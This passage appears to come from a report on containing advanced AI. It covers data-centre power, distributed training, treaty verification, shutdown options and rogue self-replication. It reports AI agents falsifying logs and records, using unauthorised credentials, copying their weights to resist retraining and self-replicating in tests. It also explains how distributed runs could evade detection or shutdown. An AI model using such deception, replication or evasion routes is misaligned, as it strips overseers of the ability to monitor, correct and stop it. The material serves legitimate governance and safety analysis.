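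Nobody knows how many human abilities an AI could perform with as little energy as sorting takes. Sandberg acknowledges that we can't say how much energy thinking requires until we understand intelligence. His reply therefore shows that the brain is no reason to think a superintelligence must use a lot of energy, but it doesn't prove that one would use little. Calculations that hold efficiency fixed also ignore better software. In the earlier example of a self-improving system, ten doublings would let the same site do about a thousand times as much useful work without any new power stations.

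### What the largest sites use now

The table lists the five most powerful AI data centres that Epoch AI had found by late November 2026. The power figures show capacity for the computing hardware alone, and cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 840 |
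| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 880 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 830 |

Including overheads, the 99 sites have a power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand. They typically use 60% to 80% of that capacity. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

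Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by the time its hardware could draw 946 megawatts, or about $38 billion a gigawatt. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of power for a year costs about $880 million, or 2% of that. Getting so much power to one place quickly is harder than paying for it. The developer of Colossus 2 installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

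A site this large can finish most training runs far faster than developers need. Suppose a run takes 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, and the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents and 27 megawatts, roughly 2% of Colossus 2. All of Colossus 2 could finish the run in two days. Developers also use such sites for experiments and running finished models, and may split one site among several customers.

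The first superintelligence would need a giant site for training only if its training run were far larger. A run of 10^28 FLOP over 90 days would take about 2.7 gigawatts at the same efficiency. That is more than the 2.26 gigawatts planned for Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the largest project in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if training runs kept growing at the same pace, the largest could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, that would take roughly 2.1 gigawatts. Better training methods could make such a run unnecessary. But even if training took little power, running half a million brain-equivalents would take 0.7 gigawatts at the central estimate.

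### What a satellite can show

Outsiders can find sites of this size without the owner's help. Epoch AI does this using company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment or chips. It reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

Builders began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. By September, images showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, and gas turbines that were not yet fully connected. The first cluster was running in October, and by June 2026 the site had reached 946 megawatts. Anyone who followed the images had eight months' notice of the first cluster and 16 months' notice of a site close to a gigawatt.

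The method also works where owners disclose less. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, analysts saw the blur of moving fans on one building's cooling towers and cars parked outside, and judged that the building was running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2, so analysts can't reliably estimate computing capacity from power unless they also know which chips are inside.

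Satellites can't show what the chips in a data center are computing. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner, and from above, a training run looks much the same as answering questions from millions of users. A company could start a superintelligence at a site that had been known about for years, with no new construction to give warning. Inspectors could use satellite images to decide which buildings to visit, but they would still need access to the records inside.

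### The same ability on less hardware

Later systems would probably need much less hardware and energy than the first superintelligence to match its abilities. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, averaged across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite both estimates. The rate varies greatly with the task. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

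These are prices, which can fall because sellers compete, even if the model needs as much hardware as before. Genewein and colleagues separately estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

For containment, the power a system needs matters more than its price. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the efficiency of running models triples each year. Chips' energy efficiency also doubles every 2.7 years, or grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together, these gains cut the power needed for a given ability almost fourfold each year. The table starts with an ability that initially needs one gigawatt. The last column shows a faster case, in which power falls at the rate Epoch AI estimates for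 cost.

| Years later | Power falls fourfold a year | Power falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 gigawatt | 1 gigawatt |
| 1 | 250 megawatts | 77 megawatts |
| 2 | 63 megawatts | 5.9 megawatts |
| 3 | 16 megawatts | 460 kilowatts |
| 5 | 980 kilowatts | 2.7 kilowatts |

Epoch AI generally includes sites planned for at least 100 megawatts and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. The system would need less than 100 megawatts after about 20 months in the slower case and 11 months in the faster one. Within three years, it might fit in an ordinary commercial data centre.

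The later rows are less reliable. If the original system did the work of 714,000 people, the slower trend would cut its power use to about 22 watts for each person's work after three years, roughly what a brain uses. For the trend to continue after that, AI would have to become more efficient than the brain. Sandberg's argument suggests that this is possible, but nobody has shown it for all the abilities a superintelligence would need.

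Some evidence suggests that AI abilities move to small machines. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. Most of these were benchmarks, which overstate what a model can do in long, messy work. A home computer can also run only a few copies at a time, so a superintelligence made of half a million copies would not fit on one, even if a single copy would.

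The owners of large sites would benefit from the same progress. If better software and chips let a 250-megawatt site do what once took a gigawatt, a gigawatt site can do four times as much as before. Defenders with large sites might then stay well ahead of anyone running the older system on small ones. Their lead would help in a direct conflict, but it would protect them less from dangers that require only a fixed level of ability, such as someone designing a dangerous virus.

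### Concentrated and scattered power

A system that improves itself by training a series of new models has the most concentrated demand for hardware and power. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together, though they can sometimes split the work between sites. If the system needs ever larger training runs, somebody has to build new sites, and construction can give more than a year's warning. If it improves through better software alone, the existing site's power use may hardly change.

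Many copies of one model can run on the hardware that trained it, so at first they may not need a new site. A coalition could use a large site for each of its members. These sites would already be known, and their heavy power use would have an ordinary explanation.

An agent network can spread its demand much more thinly, because agents exchange text, and a thousand-word message is only a few kilobytes. If agents using a gigawatt in total were spread evenly over 1,000 data centres, they would use one megawatt in each. Even if they all ran in the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, they would take up only about 6% of the computing hardware's capacity. Normal use varies by more than that, so an electricity meter would be unlikely to reveal the network.

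Copies outside any operator's control can start with even less. Ten chips at 1.4 kilowatts each draw 14 kilowatts, which an office building can supply. At the central estimate, though, each chip provides only one brain-equivalent, so doing the work of 50,000 experts at ten times their speed would take 500,000 chips. Thieves would need 700 megawatts to run a stolen superintelligence of that size in its first year. On the slower trend, a system with the same abilities would need about 11 megawatts three years later, and thieves could hide that power use by spreading it across many rented machines.

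## Where the hardware is and who runs it

Thieves can scatter copies of a finished model across many rented machines because the copies need to exchange almost no data. But during training, thousands of chips process different batches of data at the same time, and after every step they have to combine their results before any of them can continue. Chips in one run may exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

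When a model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the chips training it have 2 terabytes of updates to share after every step. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second moves 12.5 gigabytes a second, so sending the updates once takes 160 seconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps to train. That many exchanges at 160 seconds each would take 14 months, not counting the time for computation. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, ordinary training of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years.

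Agents that exchange text need far less bandwidth. An agent writing 50 tokens a second produces about 200 bytes a second, so the 150,000 instances that could run on the training hardware in the earlier example would together produce 240 megabits a second, which one fast home connection can carry.

Distance also adds delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so between sites 10,000 kilometres apart, a message and its reply take at least 100 milliseconds. Two agents that send each other reports lose almost no time, since each writes only five tokens in that period. But if engineers put half a model's layers at each site, every token would require a round trip before the next could begin, so an instance could write at most ten tokens a second.

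The delay matters more the faster a system thinks. A delay of 100 milliseconds would seem like 17 minutes to Bostrom's emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain, and like more than a day to one running at a million times the speed. A very fast, tightly integrated mind would therefore work best in one place, while a group of agents could span continents.

### Training across several sites

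Developers have good reasons to spread training out. It is hard to get several gigawatts of power in one place, and many companies have chips standing idle in different cities. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
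3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved and sends only that difference.
4. The method averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared model, from which every site starts the next round.

If θ is the set of weights at the start of a round, θₘ the weights at site m after H steps, and M the number of sites, the average difference is:

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

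The method treats Δ as if it came from one very large training step. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which works better than plain averaging.

The table applies this to the trillion-parameter model, assuming 235,000 steps in 90 days, or one every 33 seconds.

| What crosses the link | How often | Average data rate |
|---|---|---|
| All updates, at 16 bits per value | Every step | 484 gigabits a second |
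| The same, with DiLoCo | Every 500 steps (4.6 hours) | 0.97 gigabits a second |
| The same, at 4 bits per value | Every 500 steps | 0.24 gigabits a second |
| Text from 150,000 instances | Continuously | 0.24 gigabits a second |

With both savings, the sites that train the model would need to send no more data than the finished copies send each other. Nobody has published a DiLoCo run with a trillion parameters, but the original experiments found only a small loss in performance at 500 steps per round. Later versions save more. Streaming DiLoCo sends one part of the model at a time while training continues. SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values and stores what it leaves out to add to later updates.

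*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, while ordinary training needed 198.

In this version, sites also don't have to wait for one another. A small central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a site that drops out can catch up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that often failed. Training split into eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that adapts to failures. The design was meant to protect against broken chips, but it would also protect a run against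 anyone who tried to stop it one site at a time. Switching off the central program would stop the merging, but every site would still have a recent copy of the model.

Training a model across many sites is less efficient, because copies that train separately drift apart. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and that with 10,000 sites a developer might need six times as much compute for the same result. The penalty seems to shrink as models grow. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) cites experiments in which DiLoCo, a distributed training method, sometimes did better than ordinary training.

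The cables are unlikely to be the main obstacle for large sites. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training on a small task over long-distance fibre and found that it needed only 5 bits per value and could miss 2% of its updates. At that precision, one wavelength of light could carry an update for a trillion-parameter model over 1,000 kilometres in about six seconds. But the simulated model had only 22,000 parameters, and large models may need more precision late in training.

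### The largest decentralised runs

Google owned the hardware in all four regions, but in decentralised training many owners contribute hardware over the internet. The table compares some of the largest such runs with California's threshold for frontier models, 10^26 FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Training compute | Times smaller than 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites at once, by approval | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,700 |
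| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | By approval | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 350 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 210 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, open to anyone | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,900 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which would draw about 15 kilowatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds over connections that uploaded no more than 110 megabits a second. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, up from about 82% for INTELLECT-1, even though Covenant-72B was seven times larger.

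Covenant-72B scored 67% on MMLU, slightly more than Llama 2 70B, a conventional model that Meta trained in its own data centres and released almost three years earlier, in 2023. The size of a distributed training run alone is a poor guide to how well the model will perform. Nous Research had described its model Consilience in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as the largest distributed training run ever, but when Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, it scored 24%, about what guessing would achieve on a four-option exam.

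Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer graphics chips, which have too little memory to hold and train a whole large model. *Agora* (2026) explains how each machine held only some of the model's layers and passed compressed intermediate results to the next. The run lasted 40 days, and its training loss stayed close to that of a centralised run even though machines kept failing.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because most of the machines only have to run the model and send back its attempts at a task. More than 800 machines did this for INTELLECT-2, and the network used about four times as much computing power for the attempts as for updating the weights. As companies shift effort to reinforcement learning, more of their training could move out of the largest sites.

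Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training run had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, then one of the leading models. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. But volunteers may not have enough hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have done a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

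A single company has less of a problem, because it can connect large sites with its own cables. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from Epoch AI, sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

### Keeping data or models at home

Ten hospitals might want to train a model on all their patients' records without letting any record leave the hospital that holds it. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the updates. DiLoCo suits this well because it still performs well when sites have very different data. Kryś and colleagues expect that this approach could make large amounts of privately held data available for training.

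Sites can also split the model itself among them, or keep separate models and share only answers, as in the agent network that produced the $5 report. These choices determine who ends up with a copy.

| What each site keeps | What it sends | Who has the complete model | What happens if one site leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own data and a full copy of the model | Updates to the weights | Every site | The rest continue, and the site that left still has a working copy |
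| Some of the model's layers | Intermediate results | Possibly nobody | The rest need another machine with the same layers |
| Its own data and its own model | Answers | Each owner has only its own model | The group loses one member's skills |

Sharing updates means a model could leak from more places. If one hospital found the model dangerous and deleted it, nine copies would remain. Dividing the model among sites avoids this, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to train and run a shared model without ever assembling its weights. Nobody could steal the whole model by breaking into one site, but a safety inspector there couldn't test the whole model either.

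Another risk of open participation is that a contributor might send harmful updates. In the Covenant run, a checking program measured whether each update made the model better at predicting text and limited the influence of unusually large ones. An update could pass such a test and still teach the model to behave dangerously in rare situations.

### Who can inspect it and who can stop it

Where the hardware is matters for containment mainly because it determines whose cooperation people need. The table covers five common arrangements.

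| Arrangement | Who can inspect it | Who can stop it | How outsiders could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site with one operator | The operator, or inspectors with access to one building | The operator | Power use, satellite images, chip sales |
| Several sites of one company | The company, or inspectors at every site | The company, if it stops all the sites | The same, plus the cables between sites |
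| Rented cloud capacity | The customer in full; the cloud company in part | The customer or the cloud company | The cloud company's billing and usage records |
| Open weights on private machines | Each owner | Every owner separately | Chip sales for large users; very little for small ones |
| Sites in several countries | Each government at the sites on its territory | The operators, or all the governments together | Satellite images, chip exports, inspections by agreement |

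Stopping several sites run by one company is almost as easy as stopping one, because the same managers can give the order at all of them. Inspecting them takes more work, because an inspector at one site would find a copy of the model and a share of the data but might not be able to tell how large the whole run was.

When an AI system runs on rented chips, the cloud company can close the account even if the customer refuses to stop running the system. The cloud company also knows how many chips the customer uses. But a customer who rents from several cloud companies may stay below the reporting threshold at each one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a bank transfer into small amounts to avoid money-laundering checks. Cloud companies could detect this only by combining their records.

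Renting can also separate the people who understand a system from those who can stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that licenses a frontier model, trains it further for hacking work, and runs it in a leased part of a data centre. The original developer knows the model best but has no control over the altered version or its hardware. The data centre's owner could disconnect the machines but might not know what they were running.

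Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, but before Covenant's developers published their model, even their training run depended on a few central services. Participants exchanged updates through storage operated by Cloudflare, a large internet company, and a program checked the updates and selected which to use. Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing the storage accounts, at least until the organisers moved to another provider. A run with many owners may have fewer critical suppliers than owners, so investigators should look for those suppliers first.

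If sites in several countries train one model together, a government that closes its own sites may only slow the training run. The other sites would still lose the use of that hardware, which matters if the country has a large share of the chips. If the sites instead run separate agents that trade with each other, agents in other countries might take over the lost work within hours.

### Checking an agreement between countries

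An international agreement to limit AI training would work only if each country could check that the others complied. Computing power has seemed the best thing to check. As *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) explains, it is detectable and measurable, its owners can deny others access, and its supply chain is concentrated. Decentralised training mainly undermines the first of these advantages.

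The largest sites use too much power and land to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a government could instead divide 100,000 H100 chips among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, each data centre would need about 7 megawatts, far below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI generally begins to track a site. Even if dividing the training run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to break the agreement could afford it.

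A developer could also train across smaller sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a well-funded developer who uses only clusters too small to require registration under the strictest proposed treaty. The hardware for a training run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.6 million. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cost $31 million, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would cost $3.8 billion.

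The sharp rise in cost offers some protection, and the resulting model would be worse than its training compute suggests. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a system only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. These estimates extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with thousands, so the upper figures are very uncertain. They are consistent with Epoch AI's doubts about decentralised projects, because Epoch AI was considering small companies and volunteers, while Rahman assumed a developer with billions to spend.

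Rahman also assessed ways to find such a run. Watching internet traffic would probably fail, since nearly all of it is encrypted and the sites could use no more data than ordinary households. Limiting everyone's connection speed would hurt the public far more than a developer who could pay for a better line. A register of AI chips looks more promising, because training across many sites is inefficient and needs more chips, so a developer would have more purchases to hide.

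Chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the signal travels through fibre and the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the cable between them can be no longer than:

200,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds / 2 = 1,000 km

Several servers in different places could narrow down a chip's location further. If many chips stopped responding at once, that would be a warning. But most existing chips don't have this feature, and makers can add it later only to those with suitable firmware. A country could keep using its unregistered older chips for years, particularly since newer methods can combine different kinds of chips in one training run.

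Workers could also reveal hidden sites, because somebody has to buy, install and repair the machines. If a run needs 1,000 sites with three workers each, and every worker independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95%. For a single site with 20 workers, it is 2%. Rewards and legal protection could raise these odds, although Rahman expects them to work much better against companies than against governments, which can isolate or threaten their staff.

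Inspectors could then visit suspected sites at short notice. The United States and Russia agreed to up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces. A discovered site might contain evidence of the others, but a run that tolerates the loss of a few sites would continue while inspectors looked for the rest. Rahman therefore recommends visiting the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

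Rahman concludes that chip registers, rewards for informants, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make hidden training detectable again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade. Both could be right, because buildings become less useful to inspectors as training spreads out, but the few companies that make advanced chips remain a point of control. A chip register works best if it starts before most of the chips have been sold.

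Even if the parties to a treaty found every training site, they could miss places where a finished model runs. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could train it. A treaty on training would also come too late to contain a model whose weights are already public.

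## Shutting it down

Once people decide to stop a dangerous system, they need someone with the authority and the means to do it. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University arrange the options in the United States as a six-step ladder. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most costly and least precise option.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer or the company running it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
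| 2. Disconnect it from the network and cancel its login details | The developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
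| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchange points and the data centre's owner | Many companies have to cooperate, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The early steps can all fail in the same incident. In the paper's example, a hacking agent running in a leased part of a data centre spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. Monitoring finds nothing because the agent sends its own company false logs. Nobody can cancel all its accounts, because it has created new ones under the company's verified billing details and no complete list exists. The original developer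 has no control over the altered model, so shutting it down falls to the data centre's operator, who may not want to disconnect a paying customer without a court order.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might reach the last step. The developer may be unwilling to act or unable to, the AI may have turned the developer's own monitoring and login details against it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. These reasons are not independent, because a capable system could bring about all four by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. Some of this has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records and used login details nobody had given them.

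Shutting down a model also leaves its weights in storage. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that even a developer that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to other countries. The weights are easy to copy, and training spreads them across many chips and saves earlier versions. Anyone with access, including the developer, could have kept a copy. Barnett therefore thinks governments would have to keep monitoring the developer's computers after a deletion, and that never training such a model would cost far less.

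### Cutting the power

According to Colgan and colleagues, US federal and state officials currently have no lawful way to quickly cut the power to an AI that they conclude has escaped its operator's control. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. In a civilisational emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. The lack of a quick legal route matters most for a moderately dangerous system at a known address, which is also the kind of system that cutting the power is most likely to stop.

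Even a lawful order to cut grid power might not turn the computers off. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Some sites also generate their own power, as Colossus 2 does with gas turbines. Officials would then have to send someone to switch off the generators, and that person could probably reach the computers too. An order to the data centre's operator is therefore more useful than one to the electricity company, and the operator can also leave other customers' machines running.

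All of this assumes that the system stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They write that if an agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order, shutting it down is unlikely to work. Air, Volkov and colleagues found in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that AI agents took 30 to 60 minutes to set up each new copy of a model on a poorly protected test machine. If a court took one day to issue an order, a single agent working at that speed could make 24 to 48 copies before the order came, even if none of the copies made any more.

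### Copying against removal

When copies are spreading on machines that no responsible operator controls, stopping them becomes a race. Suppose each copy starts b new ones a week on average, and people remove a share d of the copies each week. If there are N₀ copies at the start, then after t weeks there are:

N = N₀ × (1 + b − d)^t

The number of copies grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if b is smaller. In the table, there are 100 copies at the start and b is 0.3, so every ten copies start three new ones a week.

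| Share removed each week | Weekly change | Copies after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +30% | 91,700 |
| 10% | +20% | 11,400 |
| 20% | +10% | 1,190 |
| 30% | None | 100 |
| 40% | −10% | 6 |
| 50% | −20% | Probably none |

Doubling the removal rate from 20% to 40% leaves about 6 copies instead of about 1,190. But the search has to continue, because if it stopped at 6, there would be more than 100 again within 11 weeks.

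A search that starts late takes longer. If nobody noticed the copies for ten weeks, 100 would become about 1,380. Removing 40% a week would then take about 69 weeks to bring the number down to one, compared with 44 weeks for a search that began at once.

Owners can also slow the copying by securing their machines before a copy arrives. The formula assumes that a copy can always find another machine, but if owners secure a share s of the machines that copies could otherwise use, b falls to b × (1 − s). With b at 0.3 and removal at 20%, securing a third of the machines stops the growth. This works like vaccination, and nobody needs to know where the copies are.

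### What a copy needs

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct danger, in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. To keep doing this, the agents need model weights, hardware, money and maintenance.

The weights are free if the developer has published them. Otherwise someone, possibly the model itself, has to steal them. The hardware can be modest. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few. Air and colleagues put the rent for the single chip their smaller models needed at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, 100 copies would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million a year, and 1,190 copies would cost between $10 million and $21 million. The agents would have to earn or steal this money, or use hijacked machines instead. To keep running, they would also have to repair faults, replace lost machines and closed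 accounts, and stay hidden.

AI agents have become much better at copying models onto other machines. Air and colleagues tested agents on weakly protected machines and counted an attempt as a success if the new copy worked. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts. The Claude and GPT agents were copying an open-weight model rather than themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one chip, copied itself in 33% of attempts. In another test, it spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

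These results don't show that a model could spread across the internet today, because the test machines lacked the kind of defences real companies use and the agents knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are poorly protected, within reach and powerful enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that several of the abilities needed for replication were improving, but only in controlled, simplified settings.

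Self-replicating AI may soon depend less on powerful machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters ran on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Small models could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process, and small models would be able to by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Anthropic had simplified these tests too, and removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

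Zhou and Freeman expect such a population of copies to double within days and to have no central point to shut off. If it doubled every three days, people would have to remove half the copies every three days to keep the number steady. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to a security report that Air and colleagues cite, and the owner of a television box might never notice one.

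An AI also needs a reason to copy itself. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's tests found no models that tried to do so spontaneously, even as success on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models have tried when experimenters gave them a motive. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control group. But a criminal who released a model could instruct it to spread.

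Barnett points out that some models could be widespread and still far from able to cause large-scale harm. A model that fits on a television box today is nowhere near superintelligence, though that could change as the hardware needed for a given ability shrinks.

### Measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines whether a catastrophically dangerous AI could still be stopped after copies of it had spread around the world. It considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and by itself.

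The most destructive method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines. The pulse from one explosion would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Building walls weaken the pulse, and metal walls can cut it to a tenth, so computers in a large data centre might survive while the public lost electricity. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable.

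Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but there is no single switch for it. The easiest target may be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It relies on 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all 12 stopped running it, most name lookups would probably fail after a day. People would lose most of the internet, but a capable AI might use the numerical addresses instead.

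Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder for an AI to get around, but the world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private cables would remain. Hospitals, banks, power companies and armies depend on the same connections.

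In the copying model, an internet shutdown lowers b, because copies can't easily reach new machines. But it also lowers d, the weekly rate of removals, because search teams need the internet to coordinate. If a shutdown cut b from 0.3 to 0.1 and d from 0.2 to 0.05, the number of copies would still grow by 5% a week. A shutdown would be most useful if the search teams already had another way to communicate.

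Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue one. Some might spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete its copies. The programs deleting copies could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find hardware wherever it could. Vermeer considers this option relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. A program independent enough to beat the rogue AI might itself escape control, but strict limits might prevent it from winning.

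None of the three is reliable, so Vermeer emphasizes prevention and plans that countries agree on before a crisis. Governments would also need to know who or what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker was one of their main needs, because the international response depended on it.

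### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lawmakers have proposed that AI companies prepare for a shutdown long before one is needed. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names the bill's sponsors as Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. They introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

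The bill applies to an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, the company offers the system to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

After a serious incident, the secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. Four kinds of incident would count:

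- an AI interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended behaviour by an AI kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- an AI hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- an AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

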